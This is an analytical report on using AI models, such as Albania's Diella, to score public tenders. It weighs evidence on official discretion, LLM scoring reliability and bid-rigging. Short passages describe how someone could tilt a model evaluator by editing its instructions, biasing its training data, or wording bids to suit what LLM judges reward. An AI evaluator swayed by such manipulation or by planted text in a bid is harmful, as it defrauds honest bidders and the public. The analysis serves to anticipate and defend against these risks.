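Rama argues for Diella on the grounds that an official who chooses the winner of a tender can sell that choice, while a machine can't be bribed. Officials do sometimes sell their choices, although the evidence is more mixed than his argument suggests. However, companies could still bribe the people who configure the software. Even if the software were configured honestly, officials would still make many decisions before and after the scoring that a company might pay to influence.

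### How often do officials sell their discretion?

The clearest evidence against discretion comes from Hungary. In 2011, parliament let contracting authorities skip the open auction and invite at least three firms of their choice for contracts with an expected value below 25 million forints (about $90,000). Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, studied 51,000 contracts for goods and services from 2009 to 2014. After the reform, expected values clustered just below the limit, which they had not done before. Authorities set the expected value themselves, so some officials had apparently lowered it to avoid an auction.

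Winners just below the limit were about 32% less productive than those just above it. That gap overstates the harm from discretion, because authorities that would have picked weak firms anyway were especially keen to keep their contracts below the limit. After correcting for this, Szucs estimates that discretion raised prices by 6 to 8% and lowered the winners' productivity by 10 to 12%. Authorities were also willing to give up much more contract value to gain discretion when a politically connected firm took part. The journal version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2024), confirms the direction of these results and finds that discretion benefits firms connected to the governing party.

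*The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) found a different result in Italy. It compared public works just above a value limit, where authorities had to hold an open auction, with those just below it, where they could more easily restrict the auction to firms they invited. Discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, but the results of the works were no worse and may have been better. Repeat wins alone are not enough to tell whether an official is favouring a friend or choosing a builder who finished the last job on time.

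Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2020), in *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, looked for corruption more directly by linking over 200,000 Italian tenders for buildings and roads, from 2000 to 2016, to a confidential police database. They counted a firm as investigated if the police had ever flagged one of its owners or managers for suspected corruption or a related offence. Investigated firms won 17% of the works.

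These firms were no more likely to win when officials invited the bidders than in open auctions. But they won 1.9 percentage points more often when officials invited fewer bidders than the law required, and 1 percentage point more often when the authority scored quality as well as price. The result for quality scoring is the most relevant to AI, because a model would take over that scoring. However, the difference is small, and the tenders with quality scores also had lower cost overruns.

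By 2011, Italy had raised its limit for negotiated contracts from €300,000 to €1 million, and these contracts grew from 10% of tenders in 2006 to 60% in 2012. Decarolis and colleagues calculate that the change increased the number of investigated winners by only 0.05%, while delays fell by 14%. They conclude that competition among the invited firms largely contains the risk of corruption.

This may be too favourable to discretion. An investigation does not prove corruption, and Italian police told the researchers that investigations typically start with a complaint from a losing bidder. A negotiated tender has fewer losing bidders, and a corrupt official would avoid inviting a firm likely to complain. The database may therefore miss some of the corruption in these tenders.

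Bribery may not be the main reason public money is wasted. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, examined what Italian public bodies paid for standardised goods. They distinguish active waste, which benefits the decision-maker, as a bribe does, from passive waste, which does not and has causes such as red tape. To separate the two, they used the introduction of a national purchasing agency that offered ready-made deals. An official who profits from high prices has a reason to avoid such deals, while one who is merely bad at buying should welcome them. Passive waste made up 83% of the total.

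If that share held everywhere, an automated system that ended all bribery but bought as inefficiently as before would remove only about a sixth of the waste. The share probably varies a lot by product and country. Standardised goods are easy to compare, which makes bribery riskier than in construction, and bribery is more common in some countries than in others. In Ecuador, *Political connections and misallocation of procurement contracts* finds that politically connected firms charge more even for homogeneous goods and services, and puts the overpricing at $475 million a year.

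### Why the results differ between countries

Part of the difference between Hungary and Italy comes from what the researchers could measure. Szucs had data on prices and the winning firms, but not on how the work turned out. In *Procurement with Manipulation*, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues (2022) had such data for Italian public works from 2000 to 2005. They too found that officials set contract values just below the limits to avoid the stricter rules. But these contracts finished sooner, with shorter delays and lower cost overruns, so the public seems to have gained on average from the officials' rule-breaking. Results got worse when a 2006 reform reduced both the manipulation and the use of discretion.

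The capacity of the state probably explains more. In *Public Procurement in Law and Practice*, Bosio, Djankov and colleagues (2022) asked more than 1,200 lawyers, builders and officials in 187 countries how their country would buy the same $2.5 million job, resurfacing 20 kilometres of road. They compared the strictness of each country's laws with the quality and integrity of its purchasing. They found no relationship across all countries, but stricter laws went with better results where public-sector capacity was low and worse results where it was high. These are correlations from a survey, so something else about the countries could be responsible.

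They explain this with a model of two bidders, an insider who can pay a bribe and an outsider who cannot. Under strict rules, the official must take the lowest bid, however poor the work will be. With discretion, the official can reject a bidder for poor quality. An honest official uses this power to keep out a bad builder, but a corrupt one can take a bribe from the insider to reject a good outsider. Nobody outside the process can verify quality, so the two decisions look alike. A country therefore gains from discretion if its officials care mostly about the public interest and loses if they care mostly about the bribe.

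The same pattern appears within Italy, where a reform gave municipalities more discretion over public works. *Discretion and supplier selection in public procurement* (2021) finds that politically connected firms then won a larger share of contracts and that the winners were less productive. The harm occurred mainly in less qualified and less transparent administrations.

A system like Kazakhstan's rating-point tenders corresponds to the strict rules in the model. It prevents an official from rejecting a good outsider, but also from rejecting a bad builder with a good record in the registers. An AI that reads bids is supposed to avoid this trade-off, because it could judge quality without a motive to take bribes. This would be an improvement only if the AI judges quality well and nobody with an interest in the result controls it. The studies of strict rules provide little evidence on either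 condition.

Countries with weak administrations gain the most from strict rules. A fixed formula is fairly easy for them to run, but an AI evaluator is harder. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, argues that a public body using an AI evaluator needs its own staff who can monitor it and notice when it goes wrong. Weak administrations are less likely to have such staff.

### What electronic tendering changed

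Software can reduce opportunities for corruption without choosing the winning bidder. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues, 2016) studied India and Indonesia as they moved tenders from paper to the internet. Regions switched at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in regions that had switched with the change in those still using paper. They had data on over 20,000 Indian rural road contracts and over 14,000 Indonesian tenders for construction and consulting.

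The paper system was easy to abuse. Indian contractors reported that people had threatened them or physically stopped them from handing in bids. In a sample of 188 road contracts from the state of Uttar Pradesh, 155 had a single bidder. Of the other 33, officials disqualified all but one bidder on technical grounds in 24, and disqualified nobody in nine. Honest technical checks would surely have sometimes disqualified some bidders and still left two or three, so it looks very much as if officials used disqualification to fix the winner.

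The new Indian systems published all tenders in a searchable database and let contractors upload their bids. They also hid the contractors' names and prices from officials until the technical checks were complete. Contracts still went to the lowest qualified bidder, and officials still did the technical checks.

Prices did not fall measurably, and in India the researchers could rule out a drop of more than 2.7%. But the work improved. Independent inspectors' grades for Indian roads rose by about 12%, and the share of Indonesian construction projects finished on time rose from 5% to 20%. More of the winners were from outside the region, and the gains came largely from better contractors winning rather than from the same contractors working harder.

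This is encouraging for digital purchasing but is weak evidence for automated awards. The improvement came from admitting more companies and withholding information from officials, and a government can do both while people still judge the bids. The study also can't separate the effect of hiding names from that of easier access. If easier access accounts for most of the improvement, an AI evaluator would add little.

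### Who controls the machine

A corrupt official who loses the power to score bids may try to influence whoever sets up the scoring. Osborne Clarke points out that someone has to decide what an algorithm should optimise and which data matter. With a language model, changing the scoring can be as easy as editing a sentence. Suppose that in the help-desk tender only company B has an office near the city hall. Someone adds a harmless-looking line to the model's instructions to give credit for "proximity to users", and B gains the one quality point it needs to win. If the same instructions apply to every tender in the country, one edit can achieve what would otherwise take many bribes.

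The best argument that automation reduces corruption, however, is that the edit leaves a trace if the authority keeps every version of the instructions. An auditor could remove the line, score the bids again and see whether the winner changes, which is impossible with a human evaluator who has taken a bribe.

The argument depends on someone independent holding the records and checking them. In Albania, prosecutors are investigating the very agency that runs Diella.

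Past corruption can also bias a model without any new bribe. If developers train it on earlier tenders and treat the winners as examples of good bids, it learns whatever set those winners apart. Brojka warns that a model trained on corrupt awards will keep favouring the same companies and make the result look legitimate. Removing company names from the data would only partly help, because a favoured firm's size, equipment or writing style can still identify it.

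A software supplier would have a conflict of interest if it scored bids for a public buyer while helping some of the bidders write theirs. Osborne Clarke describes Tendios, the platform that Asturias uses to prepare tender documents, as a tool for both public bodies and private companies. Asturias does not use it to score bids, and there is no suggestion of misuse.

Supervisors can misuse their power too. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, that shifted authority to some of them from the monitors who approve purchases. Prices fell by 9% with no loss of quality, and the effect was stronger where monitors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. In VoxDev's *Autonomy*, the researchers argue for giving officers more freedom and auditing purchases rigorously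 afterwards. A government that moves decisions from officials to the operators of a model should also ask who will check the operators.

### Where corruption can move

Even an honest evaluator will favour a particular company if a corrupt official has written the criteria to suit it. In the Italian town of Santa Maria Capua Vetere, officials drafted calls for tenders on the advice of the firms they favoured. The scoring formulas rewarded things those firms could offer, such as a specific brand of machinery. Italy's Supreme Court confirmed the convictions in 2007, according to Decarolis and colleagues. An AI that applied those formulas correctly would have picked the same winners.

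An official can favour a bidder through the choice of weights alone. If the city in the help-desk tender had given price 35 points and quality 65, instead of 40 and 60, and the panel had judged the bids in the same way, B would have won by 91.40 to 91.33. An official must fix the weights before the bids arrive, but one who knows that B is good and expensive can guess which way to move them. Both sets of weights are easy to defend in public. Bidders can also exploit a fixed formula without an official's help.

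Officials can also keep a contract out of the automated system. If automation applies only above a certain value, they can estimate the contract's value at just below that threshold, as many apparently did in Hungary, or split one purchase into several small ones.

Officials can also favour a company through renegotiation after the award. Ganuza (2021), in *Renegotiation and Discrimination in Symmetric Procurement Auctions*, shows how an authority can do this even when it treats all bids equally. The authority specifies the project poorly so that it will have to renegotiate the contract later. Suppose the favourite expects to gain €150,000 from renegotiation and an equally efficient rival expects only €50,000. The favourite can then bid €100,000 less and win on price, even though the bids are evaluated correctly, and the public pays the difference later.

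Corruption can also occur through subcontracts, which a system that stops at the award does not cover. Decarolis and colleagues write that subcontracts are usually considered the most important channel for turning public money into cash for bribes. Among the Italian firms that subcontracted, those under investigation were over 60% more likely to pass work to other investigated firms.

### Software that only raises the alarm

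Some governments use software to find suspicious tenders and leave the decision to people. Brazil's comptroller general developed Alice, which, according to Brojka, looks for fraud and other risks in real time. Auditors may therefore be able to step in before anyone signs a contract. Ukraine's Dozorro, a monitoring platform run by the anti-corruption group Transparency International Ukraine, helps citizens and activists find and report questionable tenders. South Korea's competition authority looks for signs of collusion between bidders, such as few bids and a winning price close to the buyer's estimate.

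Spain's competition authority has a similar tool, BRAVA, which classifies bids to detect collusion. Osborne Clarke expects generative AI to compare the text of bids as well, and cites a Spanish construction cartel whose members submitted virtually identical technical reports. Similar wording may become a less reliable sign of collusion as honest companies write their bids with the same few language models.

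Osborne Clarke gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate for BRAVA. A true hit rate is hard to measure for any such tool, because nobody knows how many cartels it missed. Tóth (2023) tested individual warning signs by comparing Hungarian contracts linked to cartel cases with other contracts. The cartel contracts were significantly less likely to have more than three bids, but a rounded winning price, another suspected sign, gave a clear result in only one of three subsamples.

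In the Italian data, even a sensible warning sign was weak. Inviting too few bidders raised the chance that the winner was a firm investigated by police from roughly 17% to 19%. If a police investigation is the test, an alarm based on that sign alone would be wrong about four times in five. A short list of bidders can also have innocent causes, such as urgency or a lack of qualified firms.

A much better tool would still raise many false alarms, because most tenders are presumably honest. Suppose 500 of 10,000 tenders are rigged, and the software catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 400 rigged tenders and 475 honest ones. Investigators could then find most of the rigged tenders by reading 875 files instead of 10,000. But if the software automatically cancelled every tender it flagged, more than half of the cancellations would be mistakes.

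## How accurately and consistently do language models score bids?

Language models appear fairly dependable at checking whether a bid meets stated requirements, but much less dependable at deciding which of two qualified bids is better. Few researchers have tested them on real tenders, so much of the evidence comes from grant applications and student essays. Human evaluators also disagree a lot, so a close award is uncertain whether a person or a model scores the bids.

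### What accuracy means when there is no correct score

The correct score for something like a staffing plan can't be looked up, so researchers instead test whether a model's scores agree with an expert panel's, whether they stay the same when the model runs again, whether the model reads the facts correctly, and whether it picks the same winner as the experts. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a program that gives every bid 50 points is perfectly consistent, but its scores can't be used to choose between bids.

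Agreement with a panel is easy to overstate. If most bids are adequate, a model that calls every bid adequate will match the panel most of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that two evaluators would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each grade. Quadratic weighted kappa, which is common in essay grading, also penalises large misses more than small ones:

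weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two sets of grades ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose a panel grades ten bids, two as poor (1), six as adequate (2) and two as good (3). Models X and Y each give the same number of bids each grade. X differs from the panel on four bids, by one grade each time. Y differs on two, grading a good bid as poor and a poor bid as good. If the grades were paired at random, they would differ by one grade in 48% of cases and by two grades in 8%, so the average squared difference expected by chance is 0.48 × 1 + 0.08 × 4 = 0.8.

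| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bids with the same grade as the panel | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average squared difference | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Expected by chance | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.5 | 0 |

Y has the better raw agreement, but its weighted kappa is no better than chance. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) also uses weighted kappa because it better reflects how serious a scoring error is.

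Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 models with human verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers. Models that matched the humans about 85% of the time had an unweighted kappa of only about 0.48. The 85% excludes pairs that the humans called a tie, which probably explains much of the gap. An advertised agreement rate of 90% therefore means little unless the supplier also explains what it counted and how varied the grades were.

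### Tests on real bids

In the most direct test, McKinley, Dohmen and Castillo had three models (OpenAI's o3, Grok-3-Mini and DeepSeek R1) evaluate 123 proposals several times and compared the results with procurement staff's scores. The proposals came from 31 IT services tenders that the State of Ohio ran in 2023 and 2024. Supply Chain Now's *AI Is Good at Picking Qualified Suppliers* summarises the study, which appeared in the Journal of Business Logistics in 2026.

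The models agreed fairly well with the humans and gave stable scores on compliance criteria, such as required certifications and mandatory specifications. Their scores varied far more on the criteria that distinguish qualified companies, such as innovation, past experience and the work plan. The same proposal could get a meaningfully different score when the model was run again with identical instructions. The summary gives no figures for the size of these differences.

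The summary suggests that a person should closely read any proposal whose scores from a model vary widely. This is sensible, but a stable score can also be wrong. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), four models rated simulated counselling sessions. The reliability of a single run ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the model and the quality rated. On two of the five measures, the models scored systematically above the expert panel despite high reliability.

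The US state of Georgia used a model on a real technology purchase worth several million dollars in the first half of 2025. The model matched passages in the proposals to each mandatory question, graded them on a six-step scale from "No Response" to "Excellent", and justified the grades with quotes. Human evaluators could change the scores. The Georgia Technology Authority's *AI-Powered Vendor Evaluation Lightens the Load in Government Procurement* (2025) reports that using the model cut evaluation time by nearly half and achieved "over 90% consistency in scoring".

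It is unclear whether the 90% refers to consistency with the evaluators, with the scoring guide or between runs. The document was an entry for an award and gives no sample size or human baseline, so the figure is very weak evidence of accuracy. The model also rated its own confidence from 1 to 5, but the authority says this rating is not statistical.

### How far trained evaluators disagree

A model that disagrees with an evaluator may be no worse than a second evaluator. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, by Thelwall and colleagues, is the largest comparison of this kind, covering 2,267 applications to two British research councils. Reviewers scored individual applications, and funding panel members then scored the shortlisted ones. The best of six models, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times with varied instructions. The table gives average rank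 correlations, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship.

| | With an individual reviewer | With an individual panel member |
|---|---:|---:|
| Another person in the same role | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The model performed almost as well as an ordinary reviewer but much worse than a panel member. The comparison with panel members is somewhat unfair because they saw the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably raised their agreement. The model also received only two sections of each application. If its scores were used to pick the better of two applications, the choice would agree with the average human score 57 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

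Gemma 3 27B is a medium-sized model that the funder could run in a closed environment, and larger models may do better. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports a similar result for medium-sized models tested on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The best correlation with the experts was 0.33, about 56% of the correlation between reviewers. The paper also cites correlations between reviewers of 0.2 to 0.4 at large American and European funders.

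*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) reports a more favourable result. A model compared every pair of proposals for time at a research facility, and its ranking correlated with the human one at between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the round. The study also checked the rankings against the publications that the projects later produced, and found no statistical difference between the model and the humans. The equivalent in procurement would be to check scores against how the contracts turned out. This is probably the best test, but it is slow, and it is impossible for the bids that lost.

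Evaluators probably agree more about bids than about grant applications, because a tender specifies what the authority wants, while a grant reviewer has to guess whether an idea will work. But some parts of a bid resemble a business pitch, and experts agree very little on pitches. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), experts scored business ideas in three fields on six criteria. For ideas in natural language processing, their agreement was close to zero or negative on four of the six, including technical validity and competitive advantage.

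Essay grading is closer to a tender with a detailed scoring guide. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. On one English set with a five-point range, two trained human graders typically differed by 0.63 points, while the best model differed from a human by 0.85. The best model did better than a second human on only one of the four English sets.

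The models also differed in strictness. On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and the most lenient model was 15 to 33% of the scale, while the average scores of two trained humans differed by about 1%. Correlation doesn't measure this, because a model that scored every essay 20 points below its human score would still rank them perfectly. Strictness matters little if one model scores every bid and only the ranking counts, but it matters a lot if a tender sets a minimum quality score. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 on the Portuguese essays, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on one strict model's scores. Adjusting the model to 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but 16% then passed when their human scores were fails. Few authorities have 100 human-scored bids for the same criteria to make such an adjustment.

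Procurement panels resolve disagreements through a moderated discussion that models lack. Under the UK government's *Bid evaluation guidance note* (2021), evaluators score each bid separately, then meet to explain their reasons and agree on one score, which "should not simply be an average". A moderator records the reason for every change. If one evaluator missed the weekend cover on page 40 of B's bid, a colleague can point to it, whereas averaging nine runs of a model would only reduce the mistake's effect on the score without correcting it.

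### Order, length, wording and language

A model that compares two texts may favour one because of its position. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position both times, and so a different winner, in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. When models chose among 160 candidates in *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), most of them picked heavily from the early part of the list.

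An authority that wants to correct for a model's position bias has to measure it on texts like the ones the model will score, because the bias can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer shown first on 72% of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a different task, the same model leaned towards the second text. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second text in that study, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was almost neutral.

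Some newer models, but not all, have almost none of this bias. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. It was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.3 points for GPT-5.4, which came out a month later. It was 19.2 points for the small model Qwen 3 8B, even though that model gave almost the same verdicts every time it ran. Most models were also less consistent on harder questions, where the median share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 9% to 17%.

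Scoring each bid on its own avoids the problem and is closer to how panels are supposed to work. The UK government tells moderators to look into evaluators' notes that compare a bid with its rivals. The order of the scores in the scoring guide can still affect the result. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six models a list of possible scores with descriptions and rearranged the list. This alone changed the top candidate on 15 to 41% of questions. Gemma 3 27B chose the last option on the list about 30% of the time, when 20% would have been neutral. Averaging over a few random orders helps the strongly biased models, and three orders give about two-thirds of the improvement that ten do.

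The bias toward longer answers has shrunk the most. Research from 2023 found large effects, but Norman and colleagues found a correlation of at most about 0.01 between extra length and a win in all 21 models. They used a single set of instructions for comparing chatbot answers, so padding might still help in a bid of several hundred pages. Models may also rate text more highly when another model wrote it, which bidders could exploit.

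Using the same setup each time, *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a model that judges chatbot answers and found that 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed, while the total score moved by only about a point. A small change to the instructions, asking the model for only a label, changed a further 28.2% of outcomes. The supplier of an AI scoring system could therefore truthfully report a stable average even if individual verdicts often change, but a bidder cares only about the verdict on its own bid.

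There is little evidence on whether the language of a bid affects its score. When Sunkavalli reworded the scoring guide, the models' ranking by strictness stayed nearly the same for Portuguese essays but not for English ones. The essays and guides differed between the two languages, so this doesn't show how a bid in Latvian would score against an equally good one in English. Norman and colleagues tested only in English. An authority that accepts bids in two languages would need to translate some of them and check whether their scores change.

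Newer models have improved much more on questions with a right answer than on matters of preference. In the study by Norman and colleagues, the kappa of OpenAI's main models on a test of objective correctness rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o (2024) to 0.61 for GPT-5.4 (2026), and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88. On human preferences between chatbot answers, GPT-4o scored 0.45 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.46. This resembles the split between compliance and differentiation in Ohio. It suggests that better models will not remove the disagreement over quality, partly because people don't agree on it either. Developers have released stronger models since these tests in spring 2026, so the figures may be out of date.

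### Missed and invented facts

No one seems to have published how often models miss or invent facts when they read full-length bids. Earlier research cited in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* found that models use information at the beginning and end of a long text better than information in the middle, where B's page 40 would probably be.

A bidder can fairly expect its evaluator to have read the bid, but good agreement with experts does not prove that a model has read the details. In the Swedish study, Gemma 3 27B agreed with the reviewers slightly better when it saw only the title and summary (0.33) than when it saw the whole application (0.24), though with 142 applications this difference may be due to chance. Sandström and Thelwall describe models' scores for journal articles, based on titles and abstracts alone, as guesses that still correlate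 with expert opinion. The models may have learned which topics and methods experts tend to like.

Georgia's method offers partial protection. If the model has to quote the passage behind each score, ordinary software can search the bid for those exact words and detect an invented quote, but not a relevant passage that the model left out.

### How much variation changes the winner

In the help-desk tender, A should beat B by 0.64 points out of 100. Sunkavalli's data can be used to estimate roughly how easily a model could reverse this result. When a model scored the same essay more than once, the standard deviation of its scores was about 43 points on a 1,000-point scale, on average across the 12 models. That corresponds to 2.6 points on the tender's 60-point quality scale. The table shows how often B would wrongly win, again assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

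| Standard deviation of one quality score | One scoring per bid | Average of nine |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.28 points | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 point | 33% | 9% |
| 2.6 points | 43% | 30% |

To reduce the risk to 5%, a model would need a standard deviation of about 0.28 points, less than half a percent of the quality scale. At a standard deviation of 2.6 points, the city would have to average about 90 scores per bid to reach the same risk. If the model scored each bid once, A would need a lead of about six points to keep the risk at 5%.

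Scores may vary less for bids than for essays, and the models ran at a temperature of 0.7. Setting the temperature to zero removed between 38% and all of the variation, depending on the model. But each model also consistently scored particular essays higher or lower than its general strictness would explain. These deviations varied by about 59 points between models, or 3.5 points on the quality scale. Rerunning the models would not remove these differences, so the city's choice of model could change the winner even more easily than a rerun could.

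Updating the model halfway through the evaluation would be worse. Sunkavalli tested five changes of model version. The smallest lowered the average score by 19 points, or 1.1 on the quality scale, and the largest shifted it by 8 quality points. Even the smallest change would be enough to give B the contract if the city scored B with the old version and A with the new one.

Models also tend to bunch their scores together, which gives price more weight. On the British grant applications, the standard deviation of Gemma 3 27B's averaged scores was less than half that of the reviewers' scores. Suppose B deserves 56 quality points, four more than A, and so should win by 92.36 to 92. A model that ranks the two bids correctly but halves the quality gap would make A the winner. Rilke and Sliwka (2026) note in *When Algorithms Rate Performance* that people's ratings of employees also cluster near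 the middle of the scale. An authority should therefore compare the spread of a model's scores with that of its own panels before adding the model's scores to price points.

A lead of 0.64 points would be unreliable with human evaluators too. The two essay graders typically differed by 0.63 points on a five-point range, which is equivalent to more than seven points on a 60-point scale. For near-ties, the UK government suggests an optional extra evaluation stage when bids finish within a specified range. The authority must describe this stage in its published method. An authority that uses a model could base the range on the model's measured variation on similar bids, and have people decide every contract where bids finish within it.

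## How can bidders manipulate an automated evaluation?

Companies can manipulate a fixed formula by arranging for extra bids, and a language model through the text of their bid. Italian builders rigged formula-based auctions on a large scale. There seems to be no publicly documented case of a bidder hiding instructions for a language model in a tender, though a successful attempt might go unnoticed. Most of the evidence on language models therefore comes from scientific papers, job applications and court filings.

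### A bid that is meant to lose

In the help-desk tender, C's cheap but poor bid of 800,000 euros moved the contract from A to B. C was admitted because of a mistake in the eligibility check, but B could also have asked a friendly company to submit such a bid.

This works because the formula scores every price relative to the lowest one. C's low price cuts the other bidders' price points by a fifth, so A's price lead over B shrinks from 3.64 points to 2.91, and B wins with its three-point lead on quality. C's bid in effect reduces the weight of price, which helps the better and more expensive bid. C's own quality score is too low for it to win by accident.

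*Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation* (2015), from the London barristers' chambers Monckton Chambers, works through a similar reversal and calls the low bid that causes it "an essentially irrelevant factor". According to Local Government Lawyer, a British legal news site, practitioners see this type of price formula most often.

Ordinary losing bids rarely affect who wins. In *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender*, Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij (2017) took 315 real tenders with at least three bids, removed one losing bid at a time and recalculated the result. The winner changed in 0.07% of cases under the lowest-price formula and in 5.41% under the worst of the 22 formulas tested. But most of those losing bids were presumably sincere. A company that designs a bid to change the winner should succeed more often, although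 it still has to guess its rivals' prices and scores.

The surest defence is a formula that scores each bid without reference to the others. The UK government suggests, as one option, dividing the price by the quality score. A would then cost 19,231 euros per quality point and B 20,000, so A would win whatever C did. In the same guidance, the government advises authorities to test their formula on invented bids, including very low ones.

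Checks on suspiciously low prices can also help, depending on where the authority sets the limit. C's price is 17% below the average of the three bids, so it would receive the central scrutiny that the UK guidance requires for any bid more than 10% below the average. C's bid would pass under the 20% rule that, according to Stilger and colleagues, various countries use.

A losing bidder who challenges the scoring formula may not succeed. Stilger and colleagues describe a Dutch municipality that rejected its winning supplier and recalculated the scores, which moved the third-placed company ahead of the second-placed one. The second-placed company sued, but the court found nothing wrong with the formula because all the bidders had known it. The court faulted the municipality only for not making clear what it would do if a supplier dropped out.

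### Italy's average-bid auctions

Some authorities automatically reject the largest discounts to keep out builders whose bids are unrealistically low. In *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions*, Conley and Decarolis (2016) studied Italian auctions that awarded the contract to a bid close to an average. This rule leaves officials no discretion, which appeals to governments worried about corruption. From 1999 to 2006, it was compulsory for almost all Italian public works below €5 million.

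In a simplified version of the rule, the bid nearest the average wins. Suppose five firms offer discounts of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18% on the authority's maximum price. The average is 14%, so the firm that offered 14% wins. If three allies of the 18% firm now offer 24% each, the average rises to 17.75% and the 18% firm wins. The allies bid only to move the average, and their own bids are too far from it to win.

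The real rule set aside the top and bottom 10% of discounts and averaged the rest, then averaged only the remaining discounts above that first average. The highest discount below the second average won. In this example, it picks the same winners, 14% and then 18%.

If every firm acted alone and submitted one bid, the best strategy under this rule would be to offer no discount. The rule would reject any firm that offered a larger discount than the rest, so everyone would bid the maximum price and a lottery would pick the winner. With 50 bidders and a contract worth €300,000, each firm would get €6,000 on average. But a firm that secretly controls seven of the 50 bids can win for certain by offering a tiny discount in one and larger discounts in the other six. The rule sets aside five of the larger discounts, and the sixth pulls the average above the tiny one.

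Firms in Turin exploited the rule in much the same way. In 2008, a court found that eight cartels, with 95 firms in total, had rigged the city's roadworks auctions between 2000 and 2003. The evidence included confessions and intercepted phone calls. The cartels made up no more than 10% of the firms in the market but won about 80% of the auctions in the surrounding region. They also competed with each other, one pushing the average up while another pushed it down, and an outsider who bid in the usual range of 17 to 18% sometimes won.

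Conley and Decarolis used the case to develop two statistical tests. One checks whether a group of firms enters the same auctions unusually often, and the other checks whether the group's bids move the average unusually far. The tests gave evidence against seven of the eight cartels. Conley and Decarolis also applied the tests to 802 later auctions in northern Italy and found signs of coordinated groups in at least 30% of them.

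The rigging probably saved the authorities money, because winning discounts averaged 13% in the later auctions, whereas independent firms would in theory have offered none. But zero is a low benchmark. The average winning discount was 29% in auctions that simply went to the lowest price, although these were different contracts and very cheap builders may cause costs later. Firms outside the groups lost out, because they won less often and at worse prices.

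Italy still automatically rejects bids with large discounts in some price-only tenders below the EU thresholds, but it has made the cut-off harder to manipulate. ANAC's *Delibera n. 217* (2024), a ruling by the national anti-corruption authority, sets out the rules in the 2023 procurement code. The contracting authority either names a calculation method in advance or draws one by lot when it evaluates the bids. One method sets the cut-off by taking a discount that the authority publishes and raising or lowering it by an amount that depends on the digits in the sum of the bids. A cartel can't easily predict that amount.

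The case before ANAC shows that bidders can defeat this method without a cartel. When they can copy the best discount from the tender notice, the formula hardly distinguishes between their bids. A tender for a €1.8 million cycle path near Rome drew 237 bids. The published reference discount was 25.956%, and the cut-off was the same. Three firms had offered exactly that discount, and a lottery among them decided the contract. The firm that complained had offered 25.9559%.

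### Writing for a machine reader

A company whose bid is evaluated by a language model can learn what the model tends to reward, even without a formula to work from. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models' reviews of 898 machine-learning papers with the original human reviews. Nearly all the models complained less about unclear writing than the humans did. The share of criticisms that concerned clarity was 15 percentage points lower for GPT-5.4 than for the human reviewers. Several models complained more than the humans did about missing details needed to reproduce the work. If this carries over to tenders, a bidder could do well by including many specifics, even if they don't add up to a convincing plan.

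Most of the models also gave higher ratings than the human reviewers, especially to weaker papers. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings were 1.5 to 2.4 points higher on a ten-point scale, while GPT-5.4's were about half a point lower on two of the three sets of papers. In a tender, inflated scores for weak bids would favour a company with a mediocre plan and a low price.

Models may also score text written by a model higher than equally good text written by a person. It is unclear how many points this would add to a bid, but an authority could measure the effect by having a model rewrite old bids without changing what they offer, then scoring both versions. This bias would mainly hurt companies that still write their own bids, which may well include small firms with good staff but no bid-writing department.

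Unsupported claims are a more familiar problem. The model that the US state of Georgia used had to find a passage in the proposal for each requirement. If a requirement concerns weekend cover, the sentence "our team provides full weekend cover" supplies that passage, even without a staff roster to back it up. Software can confirm that the sentence appears in the bid, but not that the promise is genuine. Such sentences fool people too, but bidders can more easily learn which phrases work on a model that reads thousands of bids in the same way. An authority can ask for evidence with each claim and write the winner's promises into the contract, so that empty promises have consequences.

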